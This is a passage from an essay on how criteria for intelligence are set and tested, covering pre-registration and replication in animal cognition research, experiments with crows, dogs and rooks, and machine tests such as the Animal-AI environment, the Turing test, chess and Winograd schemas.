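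Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out whether wishful thinking was responsible. They looked at people who believed that home care was better but used day care, or planned to. Wishful thinking should have led this group to favour the studies that supported day care, but they favoured the ones that fitted their beliefs. So someone can shift a criterion without feeling threatened or wanting a particular answer.

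Rejecting a test because of its result can be reasonable. If bathroom scales show that an adult weighs ten kilos, it is sensible to conclude that the scales are broken. Someone who commits to a test beforehand gives up some freedom to reason this way. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one if they also say beforehand how they would check whether the test had malfunctioned.

People's memory of what they expected is a poor substitute for a written commitment. In Ebersole's other experiments, people predicted their scores on a hard anagram task either before or after doing it. Those who "predicted" afterwards came closer to their real scores and revised their opinion of their own verbal ability less. A critic who says, after a machine passes a test, that they never thought the test proved much may be sincere and still be wrong about what they used to think.

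All these participants were members of the public, but there is some evidence about experts. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, followed 1,096 psychologists while large projects repeated well-known experiments. The psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had said they would, though less than Bayesian updating would require if they trusted the new results. They did not become more critical of a replication when criticism would have protected their earlier opinion. These results are more encouraging than those from the public, perhaps partly because the psychologists had recorded their opinions first. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* applies blinding, a related idea, to political partisans, who are perhaps a better model for the people in some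 arguments about AI.

### A consistent criterion can still be a bad one

The largest relevant comparison is *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), which tested 30 ways of reducing favouritism towards good-looking people. Participants accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society based on two grade averages, an interview score and a recommendation, shown alongside a photograph. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest, so each decision had a right answer.

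Some participants got a ready-made rule or set of criteria, and others had to work out their own. The table gives results from the first two studies for six of the 31 conditions. Favouritism is how much lower participants set the bar for attractive applicants, and zero means they treated both groups alike.

| Condition | Who chose the criterion | Favouritism (studies 1 and 2) | Correct decisions (studies 1 and 2) |
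|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Nobody | 0.10 and 0.12 | 66.5% and 67.8% |
| Two-out-of-three rule | Researchers | 0.04 and 0.02 | 79.5% and 80.3% |
| Criteria reinforcement exercise | Researchers | 0.03 and 0.01 | 74.6% and 73.7% |
| Propositional-statistical learning | Researchers | 0.04 and 0.00 | 65.3% and 64.5% |
| Criteria from mean values | Participants | 0.04 and 0.04 | 65.7% and 67.4% |
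| Single-criterion exercise | Participants | 0.03 and 0.06 | 66.2% and 65.0% |

People who chose their own criteria in these exercises treated the two groups more evenly, but were no better at finding the qualified applicants. The researchers' third method had the same weakness, while their first two made people both more even-handed and more accurate. Committing to a criterion can therefore make judgments more consistent without making them more accurate.

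Roy and colleagues also tried seven softer remedies, which warned people about bias or gave general advice for overcoming it, and none reduced favouritism. Telling participants that they would have to justify a decision afterwards made no difference either. The task was hypothetical, and the bias concerned looks instead of gender, so the study is not a replication of the 2005 experiment. Evidence from real hiring is also mixed. In *Designing Gender Equity*, Mocanu (2024) studied public-sector jobs in Brazil, where a rule change had reduced employers' discretion. Limiting discretion within the existing selection methods, or adding new impartial ones, cut the gender gap in hiring by a third, but abolishing subjective methods such as interviews did not help.

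### How researchers commit themselves

Scientists can often analyse the same data in many ways. They can leave out an unusual animal, stop testing early, or switch from measuring the number of correct choices to measuring the time taken to choose. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated that when researchers combine four common liberties of this kind and report whichever result is statistically significant, their chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises from a nominal 5% to about 61%.

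Pre-registration is meant to stop researchers from making such choices after seeing the data. They deposit their plan in a public registry beforehand, and it should include the number of subjects, the grounds for excluding any of them and the statistical test. They may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which analyses they had planned.

A *registered report* goes further by involving the journal. The researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they have any results. Reviewers can demand changes, and once they are satisfied, the journal accepts the article in principle. It then publishes the completed study whatever the outcome, provided that the researchers followed the plan and the checks they specified in advance show that the experiment worked. The reviewers therefore judge the method without knowing the results, much like the people in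 Ebersole's commitment group.

A registered report would have changed the dispute over the cleaner wrasse. Gallup joined the reviewers at *Science* after the fish had passed the mirror test. He would instead have had to ask for his controls before the result was known, and the journal could not have used the result as a reason to reject the paper.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is implausibly high. If studies detect real effects 80% of the time, only 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were correct. If half the hypotheses were correct and 5% of the wrong ones passed by chance, the figure would be about 43%, close to the 44%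 for registered reports.

The gap may exaggerate the format's effect. More than half the registered reports were replications, and researchers often choose to replicate findings they doubt. But even among the reports that tested new ideas, only about half had positive results.

In medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. The treatment improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those decades, such as the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not account for the whole drop.

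Pre-registration looks much weaker when the journal hasn't promised to publish the study whatever the result. In *Preregistration in practice* (2024), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 that were not. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results about as often, and their effects were no smaller. One reason may be that researchers can still leave a disappointing result unpublished.

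Researchers who commit to a plan beforehand often depart from it. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* had awarded a badge for pre-registration. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Most deviations concerned the sample size, the exclusions or the statistical analysis, which are choices that pre-registration is supposed to settle in advance. Departing from a plan is sometimes right, for instance when the planned test doesn't suit the data. But readers who see the badge and don't open the plan will assume that the researchers followed it.

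### Seven animals

The case for committing early is stronger in animal cognition than in most fields, because its experiments have so few subjects. In *Trialling meta-research in comparative cognition* (2020), Benjamin Farrar and colleagues surveyed 116 experiments across 43 species on how animals understand physical objects, and found that the median experiment had seven animals.

Suppose seven animals each choose once between two cups, and their species has a moderate ability, choosing correctly 70% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is statistically significant only if all seven choose correctly, which happens with probability 0.7^7, or about 8%. If journals publish only significant results, every published study will report a perfect score, and about 92% of attempts to repeat it will fail, even if nobody cheats and the animals do have some ability. With 50 animals, the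 chance of a significant result would be about 78%, and the published scores would be much closer to 70%.

Farrar's team found signs of this in the published record. Suspiciously few results fell just short of significance, and the pattern for groups of animals was consistent with some exaggerated effects. The evidence for individual animals was better. Researchers often test one animal many times, which can show that a particular crow solves a problem even when it provides little evidence about crows in general. Between 10% and 17% of the papers did report negative results.

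Researchers in the field know about these problems. In the 2021 survey of 210 of them cited earlier, 73% thought that some areas of animal cognition could face a "replication crisis" if replications were attempted. Respondents said that most of their own studies had been published, but that the unpublished ones often had negative or inconclusive results, or results that challenged a favoured theory. Few admitted to using questionable research practices themselves. Of the responses about other researchers, about 53% were that they sometimes used such practices and 28% that they often did. These answers can't all be accurate unless the researchers who use such practices didn't take the survey.

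One of the more troubling failures involved Eurasian jays, whose mental abilities had seemed well established. Earlier experiments had suggested that they hide food differently depending on what a watching bird can see or wants to eat. Piero Amodio, Nicola Clayton and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments, some of them replications, and found little evidence of either effect. They deserve credit for publishing this. Clayton had played a leading part in the earlier work, so the failure is harder than usual to blame on a laboratory unfamiliar with the methods.

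When a replication fails, people can nearly always find a difference to explain it, such as the second group of animals being older, hand-raised or looked after by a different keeper. Tierney and colleagues sensibly give little weight to explanations proposed after the failure, partly because effects that fail to replicate tend to fail at most sites. But they take a difference seriously if someone predicts it beforehand and a study then finds it. For example, in their own hiring study, they suspected that experienced participants might recognise the experiment and try not to look sexist. They registered that prediction and asked about previous participation, and the people who had taken part in similar studies did favour women.

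In 2018 Jennifer Vonk and Mark Krause announced that the journal *Animal Behavior and Cognition* would accept pre-registered reports, so that publication would depend on the question and method rather than on how the animals performed. Reviewing the method before the experiment also helps in this field because an ape is new to a problem only once. If a reviewer thinks of a missing control afterwards, the researchers may have no untrained apes left to run it on.

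### What the large collaborations found

Another remedy is to pool animals from many sites and have everyone use the same procedure. ManyPrimates, a network of primate researchers, began with a test of short-term memory. An animal watched someone hide food and had to remember where it was for 0, 15 or 30 seconds. The first study, published in 2019, covered 176 animals of 12 species at 11 sites. A second, in 2022, covered 421 animals of 41 species. Animals did worse after longer delays, as expected. Closely related species had similar scores, and apes generally did better than monkeys and lemurs. But related species also tend to live in similar groups and habitats, so the researchers could not tell how much each factor contributed.

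ManyDogs took on the more contentious question of why dogs follow a pointing finger. They may take pointing as a message, or they may have just learned that food tends to be where hands point. The researchers registered their hypotheses, methods and analysis before testing 455 dogs at 20 sites. In one condition, the experimenter made eye contact, said the dog's name and pointed at a cup containing food. In the other, the experimenter cleared their throat and pointed without making eye contact. A dog that sees pointing as communication might be expected to respond better to the first.

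*ManyDogs 1* (2023) reports that the dogs did better than chance in both conditions, with no significant difference between the two, and that this was consistent across sites. They also followed the pointing less often than earlier studies had suggested they would. The team had used a difficult version of the task, in which the experimenter pointed with the arm farther from the cup and lowered it before the dog chose. So a finding that had seemed one of the safest in the field turned out to depend quite heavily on how a person points.

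To measure wariness of new things, ManyBirds researchers timed how long birds took to approach familiar food with and without a strange object beside it. By 2025 they had tested 1,439 birds of 136 species. Species with specialised diets were warier than those that eat many things, and migratory species were warier than those that don't migrate. Such differences would be almost impossible to detect by comparing separate small studies, since each laboratory would have used its own objects and time limit.

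These projects deal well with chance and local quirks, but they are less help in working out what a test measures. A monkey may fail the memory task because it lost interest during the delay, and testing 400 more animals the same way would only measure the combined effect of memory and patience more precisely.

### Fixing the analysis is not fixing the meaning

The ManyDogs result also leaves the original dispute open. We would expect equal performance in the two conditions if pointing is only a learned cue, but also if dogs treat every pointing gesture as a message, whether or not the person looks at them first. And since the dogs followed this kind of pointing weakly, a small effect of eye contact would have been hard to detect. The registration settled how to compare the two conditions, but that did not require both sides to agree on what the comparison would prove.

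The main limitation of pre-registration in disputes about mental abilities is that a plan can specify the number of crows, the number of trials and the statistical test without committing anyone to a view of what success would show. The New Caledonian crow experiment was pre-registered, for example, but the birds' success did not settle whether they were imagining the future.

Participants in the police-chief and child-care experiments committed beforehand to which qualifications or methods they would respect, not to a statistical analysis. The experiments therefore support writing down in advance what a result will mean, which many pre-registrations leave out. A registration also binds only the people who write it. A sceptic who had no part in it can still object to the method after seeing the result, and an enthusiast can read far more into a pass than the researchers did.

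Tierney and colleagues made a fuller commitment before their hiring study by setting out what four rival theories predicted on eight questions. One theory predicted that participants would shift the criteria to suit men. Another predicted that stereotypes would distort participants' impressions of the applicants but leave the criteria unchanged. The other two predicted that participants would favour women, either out of political conviction or to avoid looking sexist. Anyone could then check each theory's predictions against the results. The study found none of the effects that the second theory predicted.

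Tierney's team also warn that a theory that predicts only the absence of effects has an unfair advantage, because a small or badly run study will usually find nothing. This applies directly to sceptics about animal minds. The claim that dogs don't understand pointing as communication will seem to be supported whenever the dogs are tired, the cups are too close together or the sample is too small. The team therefore want every competing theory to predict at least one effect that should appear. Someone who thinks that an animal is only using a learned cue would have to name the cue and say what mistake the animal will make when the cue is misleading.

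## Should a criterion be a pass mark or a pattern?

Predicting an animal's mistakes matters because a success usually fits several explanations. In 2006 the psychologist Amanda Seed and her colleagues gave eight rooks a transparent tube with food inside and two holes that looked like traps, one real and one a decoy. In one version of the tube the food slid over the top of the decoy, and in the other it fell through the decoy to where the bird could reach it. Seven rooks learned to get the food out of the version they were given first, and all seven then solved the other.

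*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* explains that the rooks could have solved both versions without understanding traps, by following one rule about appearances, such as avoiding the hole with a black disc at the bottom. Seed's team therefore built two more tubes that no single visual rule could solve. Only one of the seven rooks, Guillem, solved both. The failures suggest that the other six had not understood how the traps worked. Guillem's success is harder to interpret. The article argues that a powerful form of associative learning could explain it, since rooks handle objects a lot as they grow up and could learn that solid things don't pass through each other and that unsupported things fall. One could also call this learning a way of coming to understand causes.

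Alex Taylor, who had criticised the raven planning study, and his colleagues use the term "not-A-then-B error" for ruling out simple association and immediately concluding that an animal's reasoning is human-like. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) explains that the error arises because many different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. It proposes *signature testing*, which judges an ability by the whole pattern of successes, errors, limits and biases it should produce, so a good explanation has to account for an animal's failures as well as its successes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a signature is any pattern of evidence that narrows down the possible explanations, and some signatures narrow them more than others.

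The idea is not entirely new. Pfungst was looking for a signature when he stayed bent over and found that Clever Hans tapped past the right answer. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts both that other researchers had overlooked the problem and that signature testing can solve its hardest version. Still, researchers have studied failure much less than success. Howard and Barron, in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, argue that finding out what an animal cannot do is as important as showing what it can, and that practical difficulties and problems with publication have discouraged researchers from trying.

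### Heavy blocks and light blocks

In a 2009 experiment that shows how the method works, von Bayern and colleagues taught New Caledonian crows to release food by pushing down a platform with their beaks. When the team put a tube above the platform so that the birds could no longer reach it, some dropped stones down the tube. This seemed to be insight, because nobody had taught them to drop anything.

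There were two main explanations. The crows might have understood that the platform needs a push and that a falling weight provides one. Or they might have learned only that the platform works when something touches it, and used a stone in place of a beak. Both explanations predict that crows will drop stones, so seeing more crows do so would not help to choose between them. But a crow that understands force should care how heavy the object is.

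Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, tested this with twelve wild-caught crows. The blocks were all the same size but weighed either 15 grams, enough to collapse the platform, or 1 gram, too light to do so. For some birds the heavy blocks were purple and the light ones pink, and for the others the reverse. The team first checked that the crows had no existing preference for either kind. When the crows could pull heavy or light blocks out of a tube to reach food, they chose the light ones in 128 of 240 trials, about half. Each crow then pushed the platform 30 times with its beak. Finally, the team put the tube in place and set out five blocks of each kind.

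| Observation | If crows understand force | If crows know only that contact works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a block without training | Yes | Yes | 2 of 12 crows |
| First block dropped | Heavy | Either | Light, both times |
| Later blocks | Nearly all heavy | Mixed, at least at first | 21 light and 12 heavy (one crow) |
| First choice after training in dropping | Heavy | Heavy, if training shows what works | Heavy in 125 of 140 trials |

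One of the two crows dropped a single light block and gave up. The other got the food in ten trials. Only a heavy block released the food, which ended the trial, so a crow choosing at random would have dropped only about eight light blocks over the ten trials. She dropped 22, counting her first, so she clearly was not seeking out the heavy ones.

The last row of the table is there to rule out another explanation, that the crows couldn't feel the difference in weight or couldn't resist the light blocks. After training, the other eleven birds nearly always picked a heavy block first. But each bird's heavy blocks were all the same colour, so the birds may have been choosing by colour. This is good evidence that the crows could tell the blocks apart and leave the useless ones alone, but weaker evidence that they had learned about weight.

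The error is more informative than the success. Suppose a crow that understands force picks a heavy block first nine times in ten, while a crow that knows only about contact does so half the time. The probability that both birds pick a light block first is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if they understand force and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they know only about contact, so the result favours the contact explanation by 25 to 1. The fact that both birds dropped blocks at all favours neither explanation. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, however, and if it were seven in ten, the ratio would be less than three to one.

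The experiment also tested only two young crows. Neilands and colleagues acknowledge that an adult, or a bird with more experience of pushing things, might have paid attention to weight. They conclude only that crows don't *need* to understand force to start dropping stones. They also don't know what the crows were thinking. A crow might have pushed the block into the tube to extend its reach, found it too short and let go. It might instead have associated contact with the platform with getting food, or understood that contact makes the platform collapse. Razavi's doubt seems right here, since a pattern of errors can also have several causes. But the experiment did count against the explanation that gave the crows the most credit, and researchers could test between the remaining ones. For example, a crow trying to extend its reach should prefer a long light stick to a short block.

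Judging by patterns also gives both sides more room than a pass mark does to pick the results that suit them. Suppose an ability normally comes with twenty features, each of which appears independently in 95% of able subjects. Only 36% of able subjects will show all twenty (0.95^20). A sceptic looking for a mismatch will therefore find one in the other 64%, and an enthusiast can dwell on the features that match. Neilands and colleagues avoided this by concentrating on one error for which the two explanations make different predictions. Anyone using a longer list would need to write down beforehand how many mismatches are too many and which matter most.

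### Do crows understand causes?

Starzak and Gray, who complained about the field's "familiar refrain", think that this question asks for too much in one answer. Researchers who agree about which problems a crow can solve may still disagree about whether to call that understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the two would instead ask how animals differ in the way they get, combine and use information about causes. Their model has three dimensions:

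- *Sources* are the ways an animal can learn about causes. It may learn from the effects of its own actions, from watching others act, or from watching events such as the wind shaking apples from a tree.
- *Integration* is how well it combines information of different kinds or from different sources.
- *Explicitness* is how flexibly it can use what it knows. A piping plover takes in a lot of information to decide whether another animal is a predator, but its response is then always the same, to pretend that it has a broken wing.

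Each species would get a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, which would place it in a three-dimensional space. Humans would also get measured scores, rather than perfect ones by definition. This guards against the exaggeration of human abilities that Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

New Caledonian crows show why a profile might help. They learn well from the results of their own actions but don't seem to imitate each other. In one experiment they worked out how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze, yet the crows that first dropped blocks took no notice of weight. A profile can record that crows use information about weight in one situation and ignore it in another, which a yes-or-no answer to "Do crows understand weight?" would leave out.

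One objection to a profile is that it leaves the yes-or-no question unanswered. A sceptic and an enthusiast could accept every score and still disagree about whether the animal understands causes. Starzak and Gray reply that the question may be badly formed. If some species clustered together, with a wide gap between them and all the others, the gap would be a natural place to draw a line. If species were spread evenly through the space, there would be no natural line, and saying that one of them "understands causes" would add no information beyond its scores.

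This is a good reply about nature, but people sometimes need a yes or no anyway. The legal age of adulthood also draws a line across gradual change, and it is useful because everyone knows in advance where the line is. A profile without a pass mark can't be failed, so people can still change what counts as general intelligence when they interpret the scores.

There is also no agreed way to turn behaviour into scores. Starzak and Gray admit this, and suggest averaging several measures within each dimension. But averaging can hide the unevenness that a profile is meant to reveal. Researchers also have to show that each dimension is a single trait. "Self-control", for example, can mean accepting a drawback to get a better reward or just holding back a response. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* points out that dogs which do well on one test of holding back don't consistently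 do well on others. In another study, 200 pheasant chicks tried three foraging tasks, and no chick was consistently better than the rest, which suggests that the tasks mostly measured motivation.

Some researchers want to describe machines with profiles as well, and some recent definitions of AGI use them. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose profiling a system's awareness, which they define as its abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They think a profile is more useful than asking whether a machine is conscious, because a single threshold is a poor way to compare a swarm of firefighting drones with a program that reads medical images.

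### Animal tests for machines

Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to give machines the tests that psychologists give animals. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, they describe a simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and food, where the machine controls a sphere that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. They were dissatisfied with video-game tests, in which a program usually faced much the same levels it had practised on. In their competition that year, entrants could train their programs in the arena however they liked, but the test tasks stayed secret until the end, and a single trained program had to attempt all 300. The tasks fell into 12 categories, including tool use, number and delayed gratification.

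Each task had a pass mark, but the arena also recorded where the machine went. In a maze with six arms, for instance, a machine passed if it collected all six pieces of food before time ran out. A fast machine with no memory might pass while repeatedly returning to arms it had already emptied. Its route would show that it wasn't remembering where it had been, just as a rat's route can in a real maze.

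*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from the 2019 competition. The two groups did about equally well when they only had to get to food. The children did much better at going round barriers, working out by elimination where food must be, and keeping track of food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly at using tools.

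The poor results on tool use show why it was worth testing the children. People often assume that a task is easy for humans without checking. For example, a well-known test for crows is bending a wire into a hook, which children don't do reliably on their own until they are about 8 to 10. If the machines had taken the tool-use tasks without the children, their failure would have looked like evidence of a gap between machines and humans.

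These results are out of date. The programs compared date from 2019 and were mostly reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and reward. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) updated the arena and tested newer programs on 900 tasks, three versions of each of the original 300. Researchers have also added more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (October 2024) put language models in control of the sphere to compare them with children and the earlier programs. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so their scores are also poor evidence about the machines of late 2026. The tasks remain useful because researchers can run them again on any new system.

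Even an up-to-date score would need interpreting. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance, such as the percentage of mazes a machine solves, from capability, such as the largest maze it can solve reliably. Adding easy mazes to the test raises the percentage but doesn't change the largest maze the machine can solve. Two machines that both score 99% on a test that is too easy may also differ greatly in ability. Capability is harder to measure because researchers first have to know what makes one maze more difficult than another.

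### When the result has the wrong cause

A machine can fail a test because of the form in which it receives the question. Language models had trouble with long sums for this reason. Suppose a model receives digits in groups of three, counted from the left. It receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 765432 as 765 and 432. To add them, it has to match the lone 7 with the 2 at the end of 432, and the other groups don't line up either.

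Here too, the rival explanations predict different errors. If the grouping is to blame, the errors should depend on how the two numbers are split into groups, and most of them should disappear when someone writes the same sum so that the groups line up. If the model can't add large numbers, rewriting the sum shouldn't help much. Voudouris and colleagues report in their 2025 essay that the models improved once researchers had reduced the grouping problem. This suggests that the grouping was to blame, so the original failures were weak evidence that the models couldn't do arithmetic. They were still real failures, and anyone using such a model to keep accounts would have had good reason to worry about them.

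Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, show the opposite problem. Some became more accurate than people, but changes to a picture that no person could see made one classifier call the Alps a dog and a puffer fish a crab. According to Voudouris and colleagues, such programs rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. This worked well while the test photographs resembled the training photographs, because texture and object went together in both. High accuracy therefore couldn't show whether a program had learned to recognise objects or only the textures that usually came with them.

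The usual remedy is to test a machine on material unlike its training data, so that shortcuts stop working. But the new material must still require the same ability. The team that tested the children points out that it would be silly to train a program only on faces and then ask it to sort cats from dogs. Whoever chooses the new material should therefore explain beforehand why it tests the same ability.

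### Should a machine make human mistakes?

If the claim is that a machine works in the same way as a person, the criterion should be a pattern of successes and mistakes, because two systems that use the same mechanism ought to make similar mistakes. Peter Battaglia and colleagues, for example, wrote a program that runs a rough simulation of the physics to judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. Its judgements matched people's, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the match extended to people's illusions and biases. That is much better evidence that people run something like a simulation in their heads than equal accuracy alone would have been.

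But someone who says that a machine is intelligent, or can keep track of hidden objects, need not mean that it does so in the human way. Many human errors come from human limits, such as forgetting a digit halfway through a sum, and there is no reason to expect them from a machine without those limits. Meertens and colleagues suggest that a crow and an octopus could have similar profiles produced by different mechanisms, and the same could be true of a person and a machine. On this view, requiring human errors would be underattribution, a little like Burden's example of giving a written intelligence test to a dog, which would fail partly because it can't read.

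Some human errors don't show that a person lacks the ability. Adults sometimes avoid a trap on top of a tube, even though they know that food can't fall upwards into it. An ape that avoids the same trap may know this too.

Both answers are reasonable, because they are about different claims. The classifier's mistake about the Alps is strong evidence against the claim that it sees as people do. It matters much less to the weaker claim that the classifier can name the objects in ordinary photographs, since people have visual illusions and nobody concludes that they can't see. But the mistake matters a great deal if somebody might tamper with the pictures. The errors to look for are therefore the ones that the claimed ability would rule out, whatever the system is made of. For example, a machine that can keep track of hidden food should still find it when the experimenter changes the colour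 of the screen, even if its other mistakes are nothing like a child's.

Language models complicate this further because they learn from human writing, including its mistakes. If crows and children both ignored weight when they first dropped blocks, that would be some evidence of a similar mechanism, since neither could have copied the error from the other. A language model that made the same error in a written version of the task might be copying it from people. Human-like errors are therefore weaker evidence of a human-like mechanism in a language model than in a crow.

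The philosophers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina advise caution in applying terms such as "awareness" and "theory of mind" to machines, partly because the terms can imply that a machine deserves moral consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it may sometimes be better to develop new concepts for AI and then try them on animals. Such concepts might fit machines better, but researchers who develop them after seeing what today's machines can do should also test them on machines they haven't seen.

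## What became of earlier tests for general machine intelligence?

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence before any machine could attempt it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each claiming to be human, and has to decide which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in a version where a man pretends to be a woman.

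Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The 70% figure was a guess about what machines would manage by 2000, but people later used it as a pass mark.

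Turing thought that success in the imitation game would be enough to credit a machine with thought, but not necessary, since a machine might think in its own way and be bad at imitating people. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had set a different criterion in 1949: a machine would have to write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that the only way to check this would be to be the machine, just as the only way to check whether another person thinks would be to be that person. He also expected that anyone who learned how a machine did something clever would find the method "rather base".

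### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The first widely reported pass of the Turing test came in June 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human, above the 30% threshold taken from Turing's forecast. But the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad English and odd answers.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which each participant talked to either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s. This format was probably easier than Turing's game for the machine, because participants never compared it directly with a person.

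The following year, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's three-player format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They pre-registered their hypotheses and recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The table shows how often they chose the machine.

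| Machine | Chosen by students | Chosen by Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% |

Overall, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games against real people. Its instructions were to act like a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it did best in earlier trials, but they then tested it on new participants, so the choice did not inflate the result.

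Turing's forecast is a poor criterion. GPT-4.5 without the persona met it with the Prolific participants and just missed it with the students, but ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of it on Prolific. Meeting it is therefore weak evidence of thought. Being indistinguishable from a person is a much harder standard, which would mean winning about half the games, and ELIZA fell well short of that.

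Even the harder criterion may measure something other than intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were more often right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Turing partly foresaw this, as he expected that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

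The people who discounted the result on these grounds were not changing their criterion. Philosophers had complained since the 1960s that human judges are too easy to fool. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), published six years before GPT-4.5 passed, the AI researcher François Chollet called the test a red herring because it leaves the definition of intelligence to unreliable judges. Someone who had accepted Turing's criterion until 2025 and then dropped it would need to give a better explanation. Turing's other forecast has not yet come true, since anyone who says in 2026 that machines think should still expect to be contradicted.

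### Chess

Chess was a more plausible test of reasoning than conversation. Chollet quotes Allen Newell, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1973 that chess was known to involve planning, search, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Newell hoped that a program would need all of these to play chess well, and so building one would bring general abilities closer.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone at it. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry instead. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

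Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. According to *Scientific American*, he has also argued that people try to keep humans special by dismissing an ability as merely mechanical whenever a machine acquires it, and his own change of mind could be cited as an example.

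The revision was fair, however, because he had predicted that a program this good at chess would be able to do other things, and Deep Blue's admirers and critics agreed that it couldn't. People could see that the prediction had failed without assuming that machines can't think. Deep Blue was a counterexample to the chess criterion, just as Goodall's chimpanzees were a counterexample to toolmaking as the mark of a human.

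Chess had seemed a good criterion, Chollet explains, because nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could also have used to learn other things. A machine can play well without that ability, for example by searching through huge numbers of positions. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something clever, critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the intelligence of the engineers who wrote the program with that of the program itself. In his view, skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new ones.

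### Winograd schemas

Researchers who disliked both chess and the Turing test then tried to find a task that could be solved only with common sense. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after a computer scientist who had used a similar example in 1972. The test is made of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Because the answer changes, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" will be right on one sentence of each pair and wrong on the other.

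*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came to do well on a test that Levesque thought would be easy to mark, hard to game and a better test of understanding than Turing's. By 2014, Eugene Goostman, an unimpressive program, had been declared a winner of Turing's test. At a 2016 contest for Levesque's test, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a program scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 questions, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

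The team includes several people who had developed or promoted the challenge, and they concluded that solving it "is not a surrogate" for common sense, let alone for intelligence. They also credit the people who had warned them. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and would not lead to understanding. In 2012 another researcher asked whether the organisers would really believe a program was intelligent just because it had passed. A third said that a smart graduate student with enough resources could solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he wrote the program that scored 72.5%.

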